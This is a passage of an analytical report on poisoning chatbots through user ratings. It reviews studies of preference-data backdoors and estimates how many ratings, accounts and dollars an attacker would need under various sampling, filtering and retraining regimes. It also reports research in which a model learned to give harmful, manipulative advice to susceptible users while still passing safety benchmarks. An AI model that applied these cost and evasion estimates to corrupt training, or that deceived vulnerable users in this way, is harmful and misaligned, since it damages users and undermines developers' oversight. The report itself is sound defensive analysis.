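The result suggests what honest votes might do to the coin-flip attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. The strange prompt is a feature found only in the attacker's examples, while ordinary factual questions resemble the rest of the task. If the regression model carries over to votes, honest ratings of factual answers would train the chatbot to connect the false statement with the strange prompt instead of with the subject. That would help only an attacker who wants a backdoor.

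### Users whom the model can tell apart

Honest votes can also fail to dilute dishonest ones because the model learns to respond differently to different voters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened even without an attacker. The model wrote every response and users only rated them, unlike in the experiments with fixed counts, so this study's setup is the closest of the group to a chatbot's rating button.

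A second language model simulated the users. In one setting, they asked for help with problems such as addiction or anger. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging whatever they were tempted to do. In each round of training, the team collected conversations with Llama 3 8B, kept those with the best and worst ratings, and used KTO to train the model on them as upvoted and downvoted examples.

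The chatbot learned to give susceptible users harmful encouragement even when they made up only 2% of users, while it continued to advise everyone else properly. In one pair of test conversations, two users named Mateo wrote the same message about losing their temper. The chatbot praised the one with an "independent" character for facing the problem, but told the "gullible" one that his wife and staff were to blame.

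The other 98% of users gave honest ratings on the same kinds of requests, but they didn't outweigh the minority as a simple count would predict. The chatbot was given a description of each user, including character traits, and this worked like a trigger. Ratings from independent users therefore didn't affect how it answered gullible ones.

The 2% is the share of users who were susceptible. Because the team trained only on the best- and worst-rated conversations, these users may have contributed much more or less than 2% of the training examples. The figure is therefore not comparable to a 2% poison share from another paper.

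Williams and colleagues also tried mixing human preference data on safety into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behavior fell only a little. The data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made it look better than it was. The model trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original on tests of flattery and toxicity.

If dishonest voters share a trait the model can detect, such as similar stored profiles or writing styles, their votes mostly affect how the chatbot treats people like them. An attacker who wants to reach the general public would need accounts that look like the general public's. In follow-up experiments in which half the users were susceptible, the model could sometimes separate the groups using small differences in their first messages, although it did so less easily in some settings.

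### Evidence for dilution

The evidence that honest data dilutes an attack is strongest where that data contradicts the attacker's and the model can't tell the two apart. Clarke's team cites an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which the trait nearly vanished once a quarter of the training data came from a teacher without it. That quarter was tiny compared with the 100,000 clean lists that had the opposite effect, but in the earlier experiment, apparently, the model trained only on the teachers' data and no trigger separated the clean part from the rest.

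For reinforcement learning, Rando and Tramèr's run with two passes over the data gave weak evidence that the share of poisoned data matters. Most other studies of poisoned preferences can't separate the effect of share from that of count. Fu and colleagues, for example, kept the size of their dataset constant, so share and count rose together, and their exponential curve could be plotted against either.

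Theory is clearest for learners that really do compute an average. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study a system that learns continuously, where each new data point comes from an attacker with probability ε. In their simplest example, the system estimates a mean by moving a small step toward each point it receives. If the honest points have mean μ and the attacker always submits z, the estimate settles on average at

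$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu + \varepsilon z$$

An attacker whose share of the points is ε shifts the estimate by a fraction ε of the distance between the honest mean μ and the attacker's value z. At a share of 0.02%, the shift is 0.02% of that distance, even if the attack lasts for years and includes millions of points. The dilution argument holds fully here because every honest point measures the same quantity as the attacker's points, and old points gradually lose weight.

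The paper's main contribution is a method for proving an upper limit on the damage, even from an attacker who sees the model's parameters at every step and adapts to them. Such a guarantee would also hold against a chatbot user, who can't see the parameters. Bose and colleagues computed limits for simple image classifiers with 1% to 5% poison and for a basic reward model that scores responses with a linear formula. They leave deep networks, which every chatbot company uses, to future research.

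### What the theorems on attack size prove

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many comparisons an attacker must add to a preference-training dataset to teach a model a chosen policy. They assume the attacker knows the training setup completely and can construct pairs of responses with any desired difference between them. These strong assumptions let them derive explicit formulas for the number of comparisons needed.

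For RLHF with single questions and answers, when the dataset already holds a large number n of comparisons, the number that is certain to be enough is roughly

$$\frac{2\,n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.28} \approx 7.2\, n\, \lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert$$

where ω† is a set of reward-model parameters that leads to the attacker's policy and the bars denote its length. If that length is 1, an attacker facing 100,000 comparisons could succeed with about 720,000 of their own. This grows in proportion to the honest data, and it would put any large service out of reach if the attacker really needed so many.

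The formula gives a number of comparisons that is enough for the attack to succeed, but far fewer might do, because it assumes that every existing comparison opposes the attacker as strongly as possible. If most have nothing to do with the attacker's goal, the true requirement is lower, and if the honest data already favors that goal, it can be zero. Yang and colleagues say the result shows that an attacker *needs* a number of comparisons that grows linearly with the dataset, but the proof establishes only that such a number is enough.

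Nika and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of examples an attacker needs to poison DPO when the dataset also contains honest comparisons. The limit is a fixed quantity, determined by how far the target policy lies from the reference model, minus the number of honest comparisons. For a large dataset it is therefore negative and doesn't rule out an attack of any size. They acknowledge this and note that the limit is useful only when the dataset is small or the target is far away.

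The same limitation applies to their surprising conclusion that DPO stays closer to the reference model than RLHF does when the attacker's target is distant, because the comparison relies on the lower limit. In experiments, however, Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison than RLHF with PPO.

Yang and colleagues have a more informative limit for an attacker who reverses recorded choices. They show that the attacker must reverse at least

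$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

of them, where g† is the gradient of the honest DPO loss at the target policy. In other words, one asks how hard the honest data would pull the model back if it were already where the attacker wants it. Comparisons on unrelated subjects barely pull at all, so they add little to the number.

Suppose the tally contains n honest comparisons about exactly the behavior an attacker wants to promote, split evenly. To raise approval from 50% to 73% (log-odds from 0 to 1), an attacker who can change existing comparisons has to reverse 23% of them. An attacker who is only a user can't do that and has to add 0.86n new ones. In both cases, the number of comparisons the attacker must reverse or add grows in proportion to n, as the dilution argument predicts, but n counts only the comparisons on that behavior, not the whole dataset.

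### A defense that depends on the share

In a later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose removing the comparisons that could do the most harm if someone had reversed them. For the simplified class of policies they study, the developer can calculate each comparison's possible harm before training. It equals β times the distance between the model's representations of the two responses, whichever response the recorded vote favors. A developer who expects at most K reversals drops the K comparisons with the highest values and trains on the rest. A gentler version keeps those K comparisons but gives them less weight.

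The defense removes votes without identifying which are the attacker's, so it discards honest ones too, and the developer has to guess K, the number of votes the attacker controls. But it guarantees that the training gradient will differ from the honest one by at most an amount roughly proportional to K/N, the attacker's share of the whole dataset. For 200 reversals in a million comparisons, that amount is very small.

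However, a small error in the gradient can still move the model a long way in a direction that the data hardly constrains. The guarantee for the finished model therefore divides the error by a measure of how strongly the data constrains the direction it covers least. If only m of the N comparisons have any bearing on that direction, this measure is roughly proportional to m/N. The bound becomes proportional to

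$$\frac{K/N}{m/N} = \frac{K}{m}$$

and N drops out once more. Two hundred reversals against 100,000 relevant comparisons give 0.002, and against ten they give 20. Yang and colleagues note that the constant can be very small and suggest an additional penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, at the price of learning less from honest votes as well.

### From written examples to votes

The experiments suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data all have a serious limitation here, because none of them involved ratings or a reward model. In the studies by Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues, and in the language-model experiments where clean data strengthened a backdoor, the model learned directly from prepared text by imitating it.

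Something similar to the count result could well hold for the reward model alone. It is also a fine-tuned network, and training it on honest votes without the trigger should do little to change how it scores responses with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's 212 comparisons might have had about the same effect in a dataset of 4 million as in their dataset of 42,500. Their experiments didn't test this, because they kept the dataset the same size.

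The chatbot learns from those scores in a separate step, where the count result is much less likely to hold because of three obstacles that don't arise when a model copies a document. The chatbot earns the reward only when it writes the response, the developer's other rewards may counteract it, and training on ordinary prompts pushes against the harmful behavior.

A developer who trains the chatbot directly on votes skips the separate step. *LLM Hypnosis* trained this way, and its attack still worked with 10,000 clean examples. None of those examples concerned the invented headlines, so the result again tests only dilution by unrelated data.

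The counts from written text apply most directly to a developer who fine-tunes on upvoted responses, since the model learns to imitate those responses. Even then, each example moves the model less when the attacker only votes for it than when the attacker writes it. In the formula for the total push, g is large for text the model was unlikely to produce, such as gibberish or a harmful answer. A response the attacker got by asking for it was already likely under that prompt, so g is small and k must be larger to compensate. A figure such as 250 is therefore more likely to understate than to overstate the number of votes an attacker would need.

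## From ratings submitted to ratings trained on

An attacker who needs 250 upvoted examples in a chatbot's training set has to submit 250 upvotes if the developer trains on every rating, and possibly many thousands if the developer trains on a sample. In published experiments, researchers skip this selection step by putting the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. The number of upvotes a real attacker must submit depends on how many ratings the developer uses and how it picks them, and the number of users alone is little help in estimating it.

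### How many ratings a large chatbot receives

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It then had about 700 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. At the 2025 rate per user, they would send 4.3 billion messages a day. The true figure is probably higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often over time.

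OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many of these messages get a rating, so the rate has to be estimated from other products. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages get a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own engineers, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Over nine weeks, 372 engineers sent about 36,000 prompts and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. All of them had used the assistant more than ten times, so casual users may behave differently. Meta's rate could be lower partly because a heart is only one kind of reaction, and users have to press and hold a message to leave one.

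At these two rates, 2.5 billion messages produce 2.5 million to 15 million ratings a day. Google's Gemini may receive a comparable number, since it had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 563,612 conversations that Claude users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Each full month contributed almost exactly 42,857 of them, which is 600,000 divided by 14 months. Real usage varies more than that, so these conversations are almost certainly a sample with the same quota drawn from every month. Anthropic therefore received at least this many ratings, and possibly many times more. About 80% of the ratings were positive.

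### What Meta kept

Meta's heart predictor is the best-documented case of a company turning user reactions into a training set. Han and colleagues trained it on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. At a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting that many hearts takes 100 million messages. At the same rate, ChatGPT would collect them in about an hour at its 2025 volume.

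A developer may not need many more than that. In a side experiment, Han and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset, using either pairs of answers to the same prompt or single votes from separate conversations. Training on single votes lowered accuracy by about 3%, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 samples. A service that collects millions of ratings a day can therefore build a usable reward model from a small fraction of them.

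The team did little filtering. They tried to remove votes that punished justified refusals, but saw only a small benefit. They kept what they call adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. From the context, these were probably requests for harmful content, not votes meant to poison the model. No filter they describe would have removed a conversation about a coin flip between two statements. But the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style. A predictor like that may not learn much about a false claim from 250 hearts, but it also won't penalize the claim for being false.

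Meta selected data more carefully for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues say the daily traffic is too large to use in full. They filter it for privacy and safety, then convert the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and remove prompts whose embeddings are close together. They sample the rest so that at least 10% of the conversations are at their first turn, no character supplies more than 3%, and the mix of languages, topics and conversation lengths matches either the traffic or levels the team has set. They describe these steps for traffic that goes to annotators and into fine-tuning, but for the data behind their predictors of user behavior, they mention only "extensive filtering".

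They built predictors for five reactions: continuing the chat, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Only the predictors for continuing and for thumbs-ups proved reliable enough, and Meta uses those two to rank candidate responses. In a small study, comparing model versions with either predictor gave results similar to those from the main reward model, which was trained on paid annotators' preferences. Checking user signals against annotators' preferences could expose a predictor distorted by many dishonest votes. But 250 such votes on one subject would barely change the result, because the comparison averages over many prompts.

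### The price of a place in the sample

Suppose honest users submit R ratings while the developer is collecting data, the attacker submits a, and the developer draws m of them at random. Each rating then has the same chance of entering the training set, m/(R + a), so the expected number of poisoned examples is

$$K = \frac{m\,a}{R + a}$$

If a training set holds 100,000 ratings and R is also 100,000, the developer uses nearly every rating, so an attacker needs to submit about 250 ratings to place 250 poisoned examples. If R is 10 million, the attacker needs to submit about 25,000, because the developer leaves out 99 of every 100 ratings. The values of R are assumptions, since no company has said how many ratings it draws from. The second column of the table shows how long a service with 2.5 million ratings a day would need to collect R ratings.

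| Honest ratings in the pool (assumed) | Time to collect them | Attacker's ratings for 250 places in 100,000 | Attacker's ratings for 250 places in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 hour | 250 | 250 |
| 1 million | 10 hours | 2,500 | 250 |
| 10 million | 4 days | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 million | 40 days | 250,000 | 25,000 |

In the top right cell, the developer wants more ratings than exist and simply uses all of them.

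These figures are averages. With 25,000 ratings in a pool of 10 million, the number that reaches training varies by about 16 in either direction, so the attacker falls short of 250 about half the time. To be 97.5% sure of reaching 250, the attacker needs to submit about 28,000 ratings. At an elicitation rate of one half, 25,000 upvotes require 50,000 prompts.

Dividing the formula by m shows that the attacker's share of the training set equals their share of the pool:

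$$\frac{K}{m} = \frac{a}{R+a}$$

If votes worked like the 250 planted documents of Souly and colleagues, an attacker would need 250 votes in the training set whether the service had a million users or a billion. But if the training set is a random sample of 100,000 ratings, the attacker needs to supply 0.25% of all the ratings in the pool to get 250 into it, and twice as many ratings when the pool doubles.

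This protection also covers backdoors, which honest ratings can't dilute, because the developer still discards most of the attacker's ratings along with everyone else's. It depends on the training set not growing with the service. An attacker who wants 250 ratings in the training set must submit 2,500 if the developer always trains on a tenth of its ratings, however large the service gets, and only 250 if the developer trains on all of them.

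Sampling reduces the number of votes on a subject but doesn't change their balance. Suppose answers about an invented animal get 200 upvotes from an attacker and 10 votes from honest users, half up and half down. If the developer keeps one rating in a hundred, about two of the attacker's votes remain and probably none of the honest ones. The attacker still dominates the subject, but two examples are unlikely to teach the model anything.

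### Filters and relative survival

A filter that removes nine tenths of all ratings makes no difference to the attacker, provided enough remain to fill the training set. Both sides lose the same fraction, so the shares stay as they were. What matters is how often the attacker's ratings pass compared with honest ones. If that ratio is s, the formula becomes

$$K = \frac{m\,s\,a}{R + s\,a}$$

and as long as the attacker's ratings are a small part of the pool, the expected number of places is close to s times what it was. If a filter catches 90% of the dishonest ratings and no honest ones, s is 0.1, and the 25,000 ratings become 250,000. With the light filtering that Han and colleagues describe, s is probably close to 1.

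Developers also have a reason to filter sparingly, because discarding examples can change what a model learns. Cursor's coding assistant, Composer, calls tools to read files and run commands. Jackson and colleagues at first dropped every example with an invalid call from training. Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the dropped examples never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

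### Similar prompts and small topics

Pruning similar prompts, as Meta does for its AI characters, greatly weakens a repetitive attack. The coin-flip attack reuses one template. If 25,000 such prompts fall into ten groups of near-duplicates and the developer keeps one prompt from each group, only ten survive, and submitting more prompts like them doesn't raise that number.

The same step means an attacker whose prompts really differ needs fewer ratings, because honest users repeat themselves too and pruning shrinks their part of the pool. If pruning reduces 10 million ratings to 2 million, the developer has to keep 5% of what is left, up from 1%, to fill a training set of 100,000. The attacker would then need to submit about 5,000 ratings to get 250 into the training set. Nie and colleagues don't say what proportion of the traffic they keep after this step.

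Their cap on characters is too loose to stop a small campaign. It lets a single character supply 3% of the conversations, or 3,000 out of 100,000, which is twelve times what the attacker in the example needs. It would still stop someone from flooding the training set through one character.

Sampling by topic or language can greatly reduce the number of ratings an attacker needs. The developer then effectively draws from each category separately, so R counts only the honest ratings in that category. Suppose a developer wants 5,000 of its 100,000 examples in a language whose speakers have left only 20,000 ratings. It has to use about a quarter of them, so an attacker writing in that language needs about 1,050 ratings, instead of 25,000, to get 250 into the training set. All 250 would be in that language, and it is uncertain how far their effect would carry over to other languages.

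The same applies to subjects that people rarely discuss. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for a relatively small share. A developer who samples in proportion to traffic keeps that imbalance, but one who raises the share of rated programming answers to improve the model's programming also raises the chance that each of an attacker's ratings of code is used in training. Hearts cluster in companionship and personal writing, so a developer who wants a heart predictor to work on factual questions likewise has to draw heavily on the few hearts that factual answers receive.

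### When rare votes get extra weight

Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts from 0.1% of messages to 10% of the training set, because a classifier learns little about hearts when only one example in a thousand has one. But this also raises the chance that a heart given dishonestly enters training.

If a billion messages include a million honest hearts, a plain random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000 of those hearts, and an attacker would have to leave 250,000 more to get 250 into the sample. If the developer instead draws 100,000 hearts on purpose, increasing their share a hundredfold, the attacker needs to leave only about 2,500.

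A developer with too few hearts might also repeat them. If each appears ten times, 25 dishonest hearts fill 250 places in the training data. These repeats probably have less effect than 250 different dishonest hearts would, since Rando and Tramèr got a weaker backdoor from repeating poisoned examples in a second pass than from including more of them.

When most ratings are upvotes, drawing equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes for training favors an attacker who downvotes. With the 80% approval in the Claude sample, 10 million ratings would include 8 million upvotes and 2 million downvotes. If the developer draws 50,000 of each, an attacker would have to submit about 40,000 upvotes to get 250 into the training data, but only 10,000 downvotes. This advantage is smaller than it looks because downvotes are imprecise.

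Meta's predictors remove that option. The heart predictor learns to separate messages with a heart from messages without one, and the thumbs-up predictor does the same for thumbs-ups. Both treat a downvoted answer the same as one that nobody rated. The coin-flip attack would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of its downvotes, which supply half of its push under KTO. If the 100,000 hearts come from 100 million messages, the developer picks the 900,000 examples without a heart from nearly 100 million candidates, and about two of 250 downvoted true answers would be among those picked.

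### Prompts have to pass a selection of their own

If ratings train a reward model, the chatbot changes only through the prompts it answers during reinforcement learning. The developer chooses these prompts separately, often from a much larger pool, because they don't need ratings.

Han and colleagues took the prompts for the heart reward from real traffic. Their training ran for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, or roughly 1.3 million examples, which the heart reward shared with the rewards for helpfulness and safety. If they had drawn all of these examples at random from the 100 million messages behind the 100,000 hearts, each message would have had a 1.3% chance of being picked. About three of an attacker's 250 rated conversations would have appeared again at this stage.

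This may not matter for a false fact, since ordinary users may ask the relevant question themselves. But a backdoor's trigger has to appear among these prompts. Dutta and colleagues got a backdoor to work through a separate reward model by poisoning 1% of the comparisons, the lowest share so far. If the trigger also had to appear in 1% of the prompts, and the developer drew those prompts at random from all of ChatGPT's traffic, an attacker would have to send about 25 million messages for every day of traffic in the pool. Random sampling would therefore protect a chatbot far better from this kind of backdoor than from attacks on direct training with votes.

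However, developers don't usually pick prompts at random, and their rules can multiply a prompt's chances of being picked. Nie and colleagues considered picking the prompts on which the chatbot's answers scored lowest. But long conversations got low scores whatever their quality, so this rule would have included four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. They instead chose prompts for which the scores of several answers vary the most. This rule would favor the coin-flip prompt, which makes a chatbot alternate between a true and a false statement, if the reward model scores the two statements very differently. That is a guess, since no published experiment seems to have tested it.

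Features of the prompts can influence a chatbot even if they don't affect the reward model's scores. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. Chatbots imitate the style of the conversation so far, and training had amplified the emoji use that the chatbot picked up from the prompts. An attacker could in principle spread a stylistic habit this way without rating anything, but would again need to supply a noticeable share of the prompts.

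### Products that retrain within hours

The size of the pool also depends on how far back the developer goes for ratings. Suppose a service receives 100,000 honest ratings a day and trains on 100,000 ratings at each update. If it updates the model daily on that day's ratings, an attacker has to submit 250 ratings to get 250 poisoned examples into the training data. If it updates every 90 days and samples from the whole period, the attacker has to submit about 22,600.

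With 250 ratings, the daily attacker gets into only one update, and the next day's clean data may undo the effect. Staying in all 90 updates takes 22,500 ratings, about as many as the single quarterly attack, but all of them enter training, compared with only 250 in the quarterly attack. Frequent updates on all recent data therefore let an attacker have a brief effect with few ratings. They also give a patient attacker much more influence than the quarterly attack does for the same number of ratings.

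Most large chatbots don't yet seem to work this way. Meta released eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month for the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions, but tests each one offline, with its own staff and in A/B experiments before a release. GitHub also uses language models to help filter out training samples that carry little information.

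Developers have reasons to prefer recent data. In a live test at Meta, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's traffic clearly beat training on older prompts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, makes the strongest case for fresh data. It describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Their method uses the suggestions the model has shown and users' reactions to them to estimate how to change the model. The estimate is unbiased only if the current version made those suggestions, so they need new data after each update. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes them an hour and a half to two hours.

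In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when it expects less than a 25% chance of acceptance. With these numbers, a dishonest acceptance carries three times the reward of a dishonest rejection, with the opposite sign. The real reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

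Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or over 33 million in each two-hour cycle. Assuming one request in ten leads to a visible suggestion, each cycle collects 3.3 million reactions, and an attacker who wants 0.25% of them has to produce about 8,300. The pool is this large because programmers give feedback by accepting or ignoring suggestions as they work, without having to press a rating button.

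A chatbot developer could similarly enlarge its pool by reading the mood of users' next messages. When Nam and colleagues had a language model do this, it found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of prompts, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings. If the developer sampled at random for a training set of fixed size, an attacker would need thirteen times as many of these signals to fill the same number of places in the set. The signals are less reliable than thumbs ratings, since the language model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of cases. Unlike button ratings on Claude, they are mostly negative, by about seven to one, so a developer might decide to upsample praise because it is rare.

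New versions of Composer can come every five hours, and programmers currently react to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours to judge a finished result. They see an advantage in fewer but clearer reactions. However, each cycle would also contain fewer honest reactions, so an attacker would need to submit fewer to make up a given share of the total.

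## What accounts and ratings cost an attacker

To get 250 examples into a training set of 100,000 drawn from 10 million honest ratings, an attacker would have to submit about 25,000 ratings. The attacker could use 25 accounts that vote 1,000 times each or 25,000 accounts that vote once. Using 25 accounts is much cheaper, but a developer who looked at the busiest voters would probably find them all. The cost of the attack depends mainly on how many ratings an account can submit before the developer removes it or stops counting its votes.

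### From ratings to dollars

Let N be the number of ratings the attacker has to submit and m the number one account can submit before removal. The attacker then needs N/m accounts, rounded up. With p as the elicitation rate, the total cost is

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_a + \frac{N}{p}\,(c_p + w\,t) + F$$

Here c_a is the price of an account, c_p the price of a prompt, t the time it takes to send a prompt and rate the answer, w the wage for that time, and F the one-time cost of designing and testing the attack. The term N/p applies if only upvotes on the wanted response are useful. If downvotes on the alternative also count, as they do under KTO, nearly every prompt yields a useful rating, so the term falls to about N.

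*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. In its simulation, lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts, because the site seldom picked that model. If a single account could submit every prompt, the only real expense would be about $440 for software that recognizes the model from its answers. If the site instead allowed 100 prompts per account and each account cost $3, the attack would need 2,060 accounts and cost about $6,600, including the software.

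Researchers can measure N for a leaderboard because the votes and the ranking are public. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, could often move a model up two or three places by manipulating fewer than 2,000 of 100,000 votes, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Nobody outside a chatbot company can do this for thumbs ratings, and several other quantities in the formula are also poorly known:

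| Quantity | Public evidence for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Ratings to submit, N | None; it follows from assumptions about the pool |
| Ratings per account before removal, m | None; companies have disclosed only exchanges per account |
| Price per account, c_a | Good for phone verification on other platforms |
| Elicitation rate, p | 43% to 68% for the coin-flip prompt |
| Price per prompt, c_p | Zero on a free account, up to its usage limit |
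| Labor, w·t | Estimates for similar tasks |
| One-time cost, F | Small in research, unknown for a real campaign |

### What an account costs

Many online services make new users enter a code sent by text message, and these codes are bought and sold. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks their daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US in the year to July 2025. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID. The announcement gives no price for a chatbot account.

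A verification code doesn't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. At the lower rate, a buyer who has to pay for failed attempts spends almost five times the price of a code on each working account.

An attacker also has to keep each account usable. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies coordinated voting on Community Notes, the system in which X users rate one another's fact-checks. It estimates that an account costs $3 a month to maintain, based on cheap prepaid phone plans, and that each rating costs $0.05 in labor, based on ten seconds at California's minimum wage. At these rates, manipulating one note with ten ratings from ten accounts costs $30.50, of which $30 is for the accounts. The estimate doesn't seem to include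 the 100 earlier ratings that each account in the simulation made to build up a voting history. At the same wage, these would add $50 across the ten accounts and make labor the larger cost.

Renting fake engagement can be far cheaper than owning accounts. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers bought fake engagement on seven social networks in autumn 2025. They paid about €252 for more than 100,000 reactions from over 30,000 accounts, or about a quarter of a cent per reaction, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Four weeks later, most of the networks had left the majority of the accounts active. Rating a chatbot requires a conversation first, unlike liking a post, so this price is better read as a lower limit for a chatbot rating than as an estimate.

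### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their purpose was to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice known as *distillation*, rather than to manipulate ratings. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

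The next campaigns were larger. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reports on a letter to US senators in which the company attributed almost 25,000 accounts to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) puts Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and describes several other campaigns. Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough idea of how heavily the operators used each one:

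| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | 670 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | up to 860 in one day |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | about 770,000 | 2,800 |
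| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 270 |

These averages are not values of m, because they count exchanges rather than ratings. Much of the traffic ran through Anthropic's paid interface for programmers, where software normally doesn't rate answers. Hundreds of requests a day are ordinary for a program but would look odd for a person rating answers. The figures also leave out any network that Anthropic didn't find.

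They do show that an organization with money can obtain the accounts, and they give some idea of how a developer finds them. Anthropic noticed synchronized traffic, shared payment methods and variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. It detected one campaign of over 13 million exchanges while the campaign was still running. In the largest operation, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity.

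Detection should hurt an attacker who poisons ratings more than one who copies answers to train another model. The copier keeps every answer collected before a ban, but the developer can delete poisoned ratings at any time before training, even months after the attacker paid for them. This may be difficult at Anthropic, which separates rated conversations from user IDs. Unless the company filters the ratings before separating them or keeps some other link, it may be unable to tell which ones came from a network it has just banned.

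In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. If the same share of dishonest ratings were blocked, an attacker would have to submit 10 to 100 times as many to get the same number through. But the comparison is loose, since some of Anthropic's safeguards, such as summarizing Claude's reasoning instead of showing it in full, wouldn't stop dishonest ratings.

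### Three budgets

Suppose three attackers each want 250 of their ratings in a training set of 100,000, which the developer draws at random from a pool. The pool's size differs for each attacker, so each has to submit a different number of ratings. As before, 250 is only an example and is probably too low for votes.

The table assumes one to two prompts per rating and 30 seconds per prompt, because the user has to wait for an answer and read it. At the wage that Selvam and colleagues use, each prompt costs $0.15 in labor. The accounts are free, so prompts cost nothing extra. The numbers of ratings per account and the one-time cost of the funded operation are guesses. The one-time cost represents the salaries of a few people over some months.

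| | One person | Volunteer group | Funded operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings in the pool | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| Ratings to submit | 250 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Ratings per account before removal | 100 (50 to 250) | 10 (5 to 50) | 10 (5 to 50) |
| Accounts | 3 (1 to 5) | 2,500 (500 to 5,000) | 25,000 (5,000 to 50,000) |
| Price per account | $0 to $3 | $0 | $0.26 to $3 |
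| Cost of accounts | $0 to $15 | $0 | $1,300 to $150,000 |
| Prompts | 250 to 500 | 25,000 to 50,000 | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| Labor | 2 to 4 hours, unpaid | 210 to 420 hours, unpaid | $0 (automated) to $75,000 |
| One-time cost | $0 | $0 | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Total in cash | $0 to $15 | $0 | about $21,000 to $425,000 |

Money hardly matters to a single attacker. An afternoon of prompting is enough if the developer trains on nearly every rating it has. But if the pool holds 10 million ratings, the same afternoon's work fills only two or three places in the training set. Filling all 250 places would take one person at least five weeks of full-time work and 250 accounts, at 100 ratings per account.

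The volunteers' attack is the most cost-effective. Each volunteer spends five to ten minutes and uses a personal account that also has ordinary chatbot activity, which makes it harder to tell from an honest user's account than a newly created one. Volunteers are difficult to organize, though, because a public appeal to 2,500 people can easily reach the developer as well, and the volunteers have to follow the instructions. If half of them press the wrong button or lose interest, the organizers need 5,000.

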